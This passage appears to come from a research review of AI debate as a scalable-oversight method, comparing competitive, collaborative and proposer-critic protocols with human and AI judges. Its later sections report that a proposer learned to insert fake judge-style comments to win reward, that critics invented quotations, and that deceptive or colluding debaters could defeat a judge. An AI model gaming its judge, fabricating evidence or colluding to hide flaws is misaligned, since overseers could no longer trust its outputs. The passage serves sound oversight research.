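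The final accuracy was 57.6% among 92 people. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment does not establish that people who read a debate do better than a coin toss. Accuracy among people who began with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more often than right.

The choice of topics is another limitation. For all ten, the true general belief is that scientists have achieved the development or are making progress on it, and the false one is that they have not or cannot. Someone who became more willing to believe in scientific progress would have improved on every topic without getting better at judging arguments. This could also help explain the result of a follow-up in which 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly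 above chance. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no outside experts checked the statements.

AI judges started from a very different position. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
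| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy, but after debate GPT-5.2 improved and Claude got worse. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 198 answers and changed 2 from right to wrong, while Claude corrected 5 of 190 and changed 17 from right to wrong. Claude's decline falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84% to 77%, so debate had no clear advantage over consultancy for this judge. The three small open models often favored whichever argument came first. Gemma, for example, was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 27% when it came second.

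The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges, by contrast, could not have known what was in the hidden stories. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it must overturn an existing belief.

The contrast between people and AI judges therefore concerns how much they improved, not how accurate they were. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time even after the debate made it less accurate, compared with 58% for people. For these questions, asking one of the larger AI judges directly would have been more reliable than showing a debate to a person. The human result matters for future questions where no trusted judge already knows the answer.

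To give AI judges a starting point closer to people's, the researchers told them to adopt either the true or the false general belief. Accuracy before the debate was then 50% to 54% for the larger models. Debate raised it to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but accuracy for the other three changed by less than two points. These results are hard to interpret because a judge that kept the false belief may only have been following instructions. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned belief and not use their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons.

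### Panels of judges

Forbidding debaters to concede does not prevent conformity among judges who discuss the debate with each other. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four people read a debate and then discuss it for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading the debate, although the gain was not significant after adjustment. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%, but average confidence had risen from 66% to 71%. When one person deliberated with two AI judges instead, the person's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which was also not significant.

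Voting gave the highest human scores. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains after debate were significant (p = .028), but they mostly reflect changes in individual opinions. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right 54% to 63% of the time after reading the debate, so combining their answers added little.

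None of the panel methods significantly improved AI judges' overall accuracy from before the debate to the final decision, and using seven judges instead of three did not reliably help. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. That drop amounts to 19 of 386 panels, and much of it may come from the scoring, because about 16 panels never agreed and were counted as wrong.

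The copies conformed to one another. When consensus was optional, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed theirs. Minority judges who were right changed their answers somewhat more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

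Deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of varying the models from that of varying the personas.

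## Debaters told to win, to agree or to inform

Assigned sides keep debaters disagreeing, but they require one debater to argue for something false. Collaborative debate is meant to avoid this. The debaters may still disagree, but they are told to provide accurate information that the judge lacks, not to win or to agree. In two sets of experiments, collaborative debate worked better than competitive debate. Its advantage over simpler methods was smaller and less certain, and both sets of experiments relied on debaters that were willing to help.

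### Three goals for a debater

*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares the three kinds of debate. The revised and retitled version of the paper defines each kind by its debaters' utility, the quantity they try to maximize.

In this setting, a judge must decide whether a model's response contains an error. Alice thinks it does, and Bob thinks it doesn't. Both write down their initial reasoning, X, and then exchange messages that the judge can read.

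| Kind of debate | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Chance that the judge decides "error" | Chance that the judge decides "no error" |
| Consensus-seeking | Chance that the two end with the same answer | Same as Alice's |
| Collaborative | New information about the truth in Alice's message | New information about the truth in Bob's message |

For collaborative debate, the exact quantity is the conditional mutual information

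I(Y; m | X, M),

where Y is the truth, m is the debater's message and M is everything the two have said so far. It measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X and M. If the judge starts at 50–50, a message that points to the truth 80% of the time is worth about 0.28 bits, and a full bit would settle the question. A message that only repeats X is worth nothing.

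Under the competitive utility, Alice gains from a false statement whenever the judge believes it. The consensus utility rewards agreement on a wrong answer as much as agreement on a right one. The collaborative utility rewards information, which is close to honesty but not the same. A debater that always named the wrong answer would score as highly as one that always named the right one, because a judge who knew this could reverse its answers.

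### When the judge should ignore the debate

Chen and colleagues argue that competitive debate can leave the judge no better off than before. They compare it to cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that senders lose nothing by sending, that commit nobody to anything and that nobody can check. Cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters have no reason to send informative messages because the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore them because they are uninformative.

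Let R(X) be the lowest error rate that the judge can reach from the initial reasoning alone. According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, the error rate after a competitive debate equals R(X). It cannot be higher, because the judge can ignore the debate. To show that it cannot be lower, they assert without proof that the debaters' best strategies make their messages independent of the truth, though this does follow in at least one case.

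Suppose that both debaters know whether a response contains an error and the judge can check nothing. Alice and Bob can each make the same arguments, just as convincingly, whether or not there is an error, and each wants the same verdict in both cases. They are therefore playing the same game in both cases. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, Alice's chance of winning under best play is also the same, so the judge's verdict gives no information about whether the response contains an error.

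The argument fails once the judge can check something. In the gem problem, a judge who can subtract can confirm the flaw in the case for 225, and the debater arguing for 225 has no equally good reply. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which amounts to claiming that debate is not cheap talk. The babbling result describes what happens where their claim is false, so it does not refute the claim.

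Cheap talk can also be informative when the speakers' interests are less extreme. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. When their biases are opposed, letting them rebut each other can bring out everything they know. These experts want the decision to favor their side but still to follow the facts. A competitive debater's goal is to have its own answer accepted whatever the facts are, so the result for opposing experts does not directly apply to it.

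### The claimed ordering

In Chen and colleagues' theory, consensus-seeking debate has a different weakness because it acts as a filter that keeps only the points both agents accept. If Alice notices that the response breaks one of the task's requirements and Bob never concedes it, the filter removes the observation the judge most needed. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, filtering a set of messages can remove information about the truth but never add any.

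They combine these arguments into a ranking of error rates:

collaborative ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ competitive.

Much of this ranking comes from the definitions. The proof treats the consensus messages as a filtered version of the collaboration messages. But debaters who want to agree will write different messages from debaters who want to inform, and the proof gives no reason to think that either set contains the other.

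The definitions also treat the protocols unequally. When the debaters' game has several equilibria, the theory scores competitive debate at the worst one and the other two protocols at the best. Suppose a response states that the sum of two numbers is even. Alice knows only whether the first number is odd, Bob knows only whether the second is, and each number is as likely to be odd as even. Alice wants the verdict "error" and Bob wants "no error." If both report honestly, the judge can always reach the right verdict. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because neither debater knows which report would help, so neither gains by lying. Random reporting is also an equilibrium, but it gives the judge no information about the sum. The theory would score this competitive debate at the random equilibrium.

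In consensus-seeking debate, the main problem is that agents can agree without learning anything, as when two agents always settle on "error". The theory hides this problem by using the best equilibrium. It also lets the judge fall back on the agents' initial reasoning, so in the theory debate can never do harm. Ordinary consensus-seeking debate has no judge with this fallback, and Wynn and colleagues' groups sometimes did much worse after debating than if they had voted immediately.

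The collaborative utility is an assumption about the debaters' objectives. Using it as a training reward requires knowing the truth or having a good substitute for it, and supervisors lack that knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters to maximize information gain, but leave this to future work. Competitive debate has a less direct target, the judge's verdict, but a trainer can always observe it.

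### From the theory to a prompt

In their ColMAD protocol, Chen and colleagues therefore tell two models to collaborate. Each model first judges the response alone. If they agree, their answer stands without a debate. If they disagree, they exchange arguments, usually for two rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and decides.

The prompt still assigns each debater an answer to defend, but it describes the task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness." Before writing its argument, a debater must think of two to four checks that would settle the question, such as whether the response violates a stated requirement, and apply them to both sides. The argument must include the opponent's strongest correct point.

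Three more devices substitute for the honesty that the theory assumes. Debaters quote the task's text, and a program marks for the judge which quotations match it exactly, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates. Each debater also names one way its own argument might be wrong, and states its confidence between 0 and 1 with a short justification.

The design depends on the two models making different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated how much errors would fall if a pair counted as right whenever either model was right. The reduction was more than 30% for GPT-4 and Llama 2, but close to zero for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which are two generations of the same family.

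### Finding errors in other models' work

Chen and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on RealMistake, a benchmark of responses that people have checked for errors. Its three tasks are writing a math problem that meets given requirements, verifying a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. They also tried the protocol on mathematics problems and harmful prompts.

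They report a score called F2. Precision, P, is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall, R, is the share of faulty responses that the method flags. Then

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The formula gives recall more weight, on the reasoning that a supervisor should worry more about missed errors than about false alarms. The table shows average F2 over ten runs with different random seeds.

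| Method | GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Better single model | 81.0 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |

The protocols finished in the predicted order, but the theory does not explain why competition led to a 19-point drop. An ideal judge can always ignore a debate, so competition should have made no difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to real judges being fallible, and describe debaters that misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims or diverted attention to side issues. In one transcript, a debater dismissed a required part of a math problem, the cost of a scooter, as unnecessary.

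Telling the debaters to inform instead of agree raised the score by only 1.4 points, and the gain over a single model was 2.5 points. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with the weaker Mistral-7B, the pair scored 79.4, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. In the paper's first version, which reported single runs, the pair had scored higher, 86.1 to 82.2.

A larger problem is that a method can get a high F2 score by flagging every response without reading it. About 62% of the responses in this test contain an error, so flagging them all would give a precision of 62%, a recall of 100% and an F2 of about 89. That is higher than any of the averages above, and people scored only 92.

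The first version also reports F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. The table shows how many of the 140 responses in the math-writing task each method flagged, calculated from the two scores. Of these responses, 87 contained errors. The first model in each pair also acted as judge.

| Method | Errors caught (of 87) | Correct responses flagged (of 53) | F2 | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
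| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competitive | 57 | 27 | 66.0 | 59% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 76 | 17 | 86.2 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 82 | 17 | 91.7 | 84% |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 47 | 10 | 58.0 | 64% |

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative debate caught every error by flagging 135 of the 140 responses. Competitive debate missed 30 errors but cleared 21 more of the correct responses. Most of the 24-point gap in F2 reflects how readily each method flagged responses. The share of correct verdicts differed by 7 points.

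The second pair, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, gives better evidence for collaboration. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When collaborating, they caught six more errors than QwQ alone with no additional false alarms, but they did much worse when competing. On the task about answerable questions, collaboration raised the pair's share of correct verdicts from 59% to 65%. These are single runs, but simply flagging more responses would not explain the higher recall, because it would also have added false alarms.

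Debate can correctly flag a faulty response for the wrong reason. When Llama worked with DeepSeek-R1 on the math-writing task, collaborative debate flagged 84 of the 87 faulty responses. Chen and colleagues compared its arguments with the errors that human annotators had recorded. It identified at most 58% of the errors in any category, and only 44% of those about required whole numbers. It still matched or beat each single model and competitive debate in every category. The share of errors identified is a more useful measure than F2 for someone who has to fix the response or decide whether to believe the flag.

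Removing the quotation checks, stated confidence and self-auditing from the prompt lowered the average F2 only from 86.3 to 85.6, in single runs. The instruction to collaborate accounts for nearly all of the effect, perhaps because these debaters were not trying to deceive anyone once they no longer had to win.

### Who is overseeing whom

In the main tests, the judge is the same model as one of the debaters. The tests therefore show whether a second opinion helps a model check someone else's work, but not whether a weak judge can supervise stronger debaters.

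Chen and colleagues ran one test closer to that situation, with two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and Mistral-7B as the judge. Mistral's average F2 was 65 alone, rose to 74 after collaborative debate and fell to 53 after competitive debate. However, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82, so Mistral would have done better to accept one debater's answer without any debate. Even when GPT-4o-mini judged its own copies, the average after collaboration was slightly below that of a single copy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the debaters need to be different models.

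### Resolving the disagreement before it reaches the judge

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and let the debaters settle the dispute themselves. Their protocol borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps two sides find the crux, the point that divides them. The crux may be a premise, a step of reasoning or a smaller question on which the rest of the dispute depends.

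Two models, called consultants, first answer separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict between the two arguments. For each conflict, the consultant labels its own argument as stronger, the other's as stronger, or neither. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, rewrites its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence. The exchange ends when the consultants agree, or after five turns. The judge sees their final positions and may accept or overrule an agreement.

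One test question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, arguing that 3 + 3 = 6 is a useful step, and also mentioned that 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The dispute depends on whether GPT-4o has a legal solution, and it doesn't, because 3 × 7 + 3 leaves out a 7. In a competitive debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for all five rounds. Disagreement Resolution allows it to concede once it finds the omission.

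Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often the final answer was right, averaged over judges and benchmarks.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
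| Competitive debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat competitive debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, benchmark and consultants, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But after competitive debate, these judges did no better than the 50% they would have scored by choosing a consultant at random, since exactly one of the two was right on each question.

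Against stronger comparisons, the result depends on which models are the consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when they read arguments the two had written separately, and always taking Claude's first answer would have been better still. Only the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the better consultant's first answers. In each pair, the same model was stronger on all three benchmarks, so a supervisor who didn't know which consultant was stronger could find out from a modest set of questions with known answers.

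To remove this imbalance, Jiang and colleagues also resampled the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time. A score above 50% then means that the discussion favored the truth. GLM and Kimi averaged about 64%, and GPT-4o and Claude about 54%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude fell to 34–36%, which means their discussions moved them toward wrong answers more often than right ones.

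### A judge with little left to decide

Nearly all the exchanges ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, accepted the consultants' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement Resolution therefore works much like consensus-seeking debate with a final approval step, and has the same risk of premature consensus. When GPT-4o responded to a disagreement, 50% of its answer changes were from wrong to right and 36% were from right to wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. Prompts that told a consultant to resist agreement barely changed accuracy on GPQA.

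This also explains why the benefit depended on the judge's strength. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 to the other two judges and ranked all three by how well they did unaided, with GPT-4o and Claude as the consultants. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. A stronger judge can learn more from a debate, but it has little chance to improve on an agreement that it only approves. The protocol helps very weak supervisors by leaving the decision to the systems they supervise.

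Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that their protocol beats debate when the judge is weak and the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration by β, the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proof gives

P(both consultants end up right) ≥ 1 − 8β.

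This bound exceeds a coin toss only if β is below 1/16. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into 25%, 50% and 75%, which makes 1/16 the smallest value β can take, so the bound can't beat a coin toss here. Averaged over all their moves, the four consultants had a β between 0.24 and 0.27, about what a model would get by always reporting 50%. At those values the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

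### The cases that the tests leave out

On each of the 620 questions, the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. This selection makes the comparison of protocols cleaner, but it excludes errors that the two models share. If both consultants start with the same wrong answer, they have no conflict to list. Chen and colleagues' protocol also misses shared errors by design, because it skips the debate when the first answers agree. The competitive debates in Jiang and colleagues' tests could not expose shared errors either, but a version that assigned opposite sides on every question would at least give the judge a case against the shared answer.

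Selecting these questions also makes the gain larger than it would be across all questions. If a quarter of all questions divided the consultants in this way, an improvement of 12.9 points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only about 3 points. In practice, a supervisor's gain depends on how often two strong models disagree and on whether at least one of them is right when they do.

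### If one debater wants to deceive

Jiang and colleagues state that their consultants are supposed to follow instructions and reason reliably, and that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. That seems too generous to their own protocol. In a competitive debate, an honest opponent argues its case to the end, and the judge sees both sides. In Disagreement Resolution, a deceptive consultant can refuse to concede and wait for its partner to give in, as GPT-4o often did even without deception. The judge then receives a unanimous answer and almost always approves it.

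Chen and colleagues' safeguards would not stop a debater determined to deceive either. The program confirms that a quotation appears in the task but not that it supports the claim. A debater can admit a trivial weakness, concede a harmless point to seem fair and report whatever confidence suits it. It can also leave out the one observation that would decide the question, and the protocol would not reveal this unless the other debater noticed.

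Supporters of competition reply that the choice of protocol should not depend on the debaters' good intentions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a second superhuman system to point out flaws in the first one's outputs. Strictly opposed rewards give the second system a motive to do so whatever its other goals, and a shared reward weakens that motive. If both debaters lose points when the judge is confused, each may stay silent about a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Two copies of a model with the same hidden aim could also gain by ignoring the same flaw.

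According to a summary of the paper from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, debate needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees about exploration. An obfuscated argument is so long or complicated that even an honest expert cannot find the flaw in it. Exploration matters because training can only reward honest strategies that the model tries. Even if these conditions are met, debate with continued training is expected to be sufficient only in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous.

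The two sides are partly arguing about different systems. Chen's and Jiang's groups prompted existing models that were mostly inclined to be honest, and found that telling them to win made them worse at informing. The case for competition is about models that a supervisor cannot assume are honest, and it relies on training that neither group did. A direct comparison would put one debater with a hidden reason to mislead into each protocol and count how often the judge chose the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest future work on a version of their protocol in which the consultants start from assigned positions, which would be a first step toward this comparison.

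## Proposer and critic roles, at test time and in training

In proposer–critic debate, one model writes a solution and another assesses it for the judge, so neither has to defend a rival answer. In experiments from 2026, critics helped the judge when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training a proposer against a critic also kept the proposer from learning to fool the judge, but some critics learned to do so.

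### Whether the critic may agree

Suppose a proposer gives the right answer, 595, to the gem problem. A critic that is allowed to agree can confirm the answer, which gives the judge a second opinion. A critic that must object has to find fault with a correct solution, perhaps a skipped step or ambiguous wording. The judge learns nothing from the fact that this critic objected, since it would have objected to any answer, and has to work out whether the objection is sound.

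Requiring the critic to object is more useful when the solution is wrong. A critic that is allowed to agree can miss the error, defer to the proposer, or hide the error on purpose if it has aims of its own, whereas one that must object at least has to search for a flaw. The prompt alone does not determine which kind of critic results, because the training reward can penalize agreement even when the prompt allows it.

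### A critic that chooses its side

Elasky and colleagues let the critic read the solution and then decide whether to agree. The two models write speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and neither may change sides. The judge is a weaker model from the same developer and sees everything the debaters see.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The difference in ability between debaters and judges was largest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the debaters led their judges by about 9 to 13 points.

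Elasky and colleagues measure the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have decent accuracy, but its F1 score for incorrect solutions would be zero.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an online account of the same project, reports the judge's macro-F1 in four formats. The table shows the scores out of 100, with open consultancy as the one-sided baseline.

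| Task, debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
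| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the stronger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's results after consultancy, and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

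The speeches after the critic's opening added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate, with fewer speeches. More text from the proposer's side did not replace the critique on the programming problems, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate. Elasky and colleagues did not run that control on the puzzles.

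### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over its judge. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the weaker Qwen critic scored 0.7 points above its judge. Critics are commonly expected to help because checking is often easier than solving. The critics in both the successful and unsuccessful pairings were much better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this difference did not predict which critics would help.

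Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges checked the critic's claims, counting how often a judge with a correct verdict had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the weaker Qwen judge in 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate.

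It is hard to tell which condition matters from only five pairings, because both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. The successful pairings also included the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues present the explanation only as a well-supported hypothesis about their own experiments.

The online account also casts doubt on how much the judges checked, describing their behavior as "likely just rubber stamping." The transcript review had credited the stronger Qwen judge with independent work in 98% of its correct verdicts, but this judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop may reflect harder problems, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But a judge can also write out a check and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

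In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a supervisor who trusted the critic could have taken its opinion directly. A separate judge matters mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and none of these critics had an incentive to be.

An update in June 2026 added three pairings on mathematics problems, and Elasky and colleagues count two of them as successes. One of these is a success only when compared with consultancy. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after debate and 68.2 after consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw only the solution. Consultancy had made this judge too ready to agree, and debate only avoided that problem. The stronger Qwen judge did gain from debate, scoring 69.0 compared with 64.1 for the solution alone.

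### Two objections

A commenter on the online account pointed out that F1 can favor debate even when the judge has learned nothing. Suppose half the solutions are right and the judge guesses at random. Its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half of the solutions, but about 0.40 if it accepts 90% of them. Consultancy tends to make judges accept more solutions, so it could score lower for that reason alone.

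Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and recalculated their results. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, they calculated that a judge guessing at random would score 49.8 at debate's acceptance rate and 48.7 at consultancy's, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% at any acceptance rate. In the three successful pairings, debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points and ordinary accuracy by 8 to 11.

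Their reply also wrongly says that the Opus judge always agreed with the consultant. That would give a macro-F1 of 37.8, but their table gives 61.5. The error does not affect the recalculation.

The commenter also objected that a critic that is allowed to agree makes the procedure a grading aid rather than an adversarial debate. Scalable oversight needs to work when a model is trying to mislead, and these experiments do not test that case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial and is closer to collaborative debate. They plan to train models under both kinds of rules.

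For the version in which the critic may agree, they propose rewarding one model and penalizing the other when the two models disagree. When the models agree, neither gets a reward, and both are penalized if their shared solution is wrong. This would discourage easy agreement, but applying the penalty requires knowing that the shared solution is wrong. On tasks without an answer key, only the judge could decide that, and the judge would have to do so without having heard an objection.

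### Training a proposer against a critic

A judge that labels solutions well at first may become less accurate once a model trains on its verdicts. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with this training, but there was no similar relationship between training and accuracy in consultancy.

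Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments measured whether the model's own answers improved. As in the 2018 proposal, users would see only the first answer, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie if the pressure improves that answer. They compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

The proposer and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as judge and did not change during training. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

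For each solution, the system asked the judge for eight separate verdicts. If r is the share that accepted the solution, then

proposer's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r.

With six acceptances out of eight, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge scored solutions without a critic, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run that directly rewarded the proposer for correct answers.

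| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The claim that debate recovers 45% of the gap comes from these three numbers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The percentage represents a gain of only 2.1 points, and it is uncertain because it is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with the answer key. If the peak of the run with the answer key had been one point lower or higher, the figure would have been 57% or 37%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

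### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot time the end of training to match. When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead, so stopping late did little harm. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the higher peak accuracy.

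They track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect verdicts, and 0 means verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.5 and the average reward is 0.80. If the proposer then learns a style of writing that gets the judge to accept 95% of both right and wrong solutions, the reward rises to 0.95 and the MCC falls to 0, although the solutions are no better.

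In the runs without a critic, the proposer similarly learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or a critic's. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the debate, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not learn to insert fake comments, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

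Such tricks are easy to learn because they work on many problems, whereas a mathematical method may help with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them.

Slower training may explain some of the stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A judge-only run at the same learning rate would show how much of the delay in exploitation comes from the lower rate. However, slower learning alone would not easily explain the higher peak.

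Two changes to the judge-only method failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, the peak was lower and the decline that followed was steeper.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. This judge was exploited sooner, but letting the proposer answer the critique recovered much of the lost accuracy, nearly matching the standard judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals didn't help the standard judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding at test time. With the weaker judge, however, the critic often invented quotations, and the proposer responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations.

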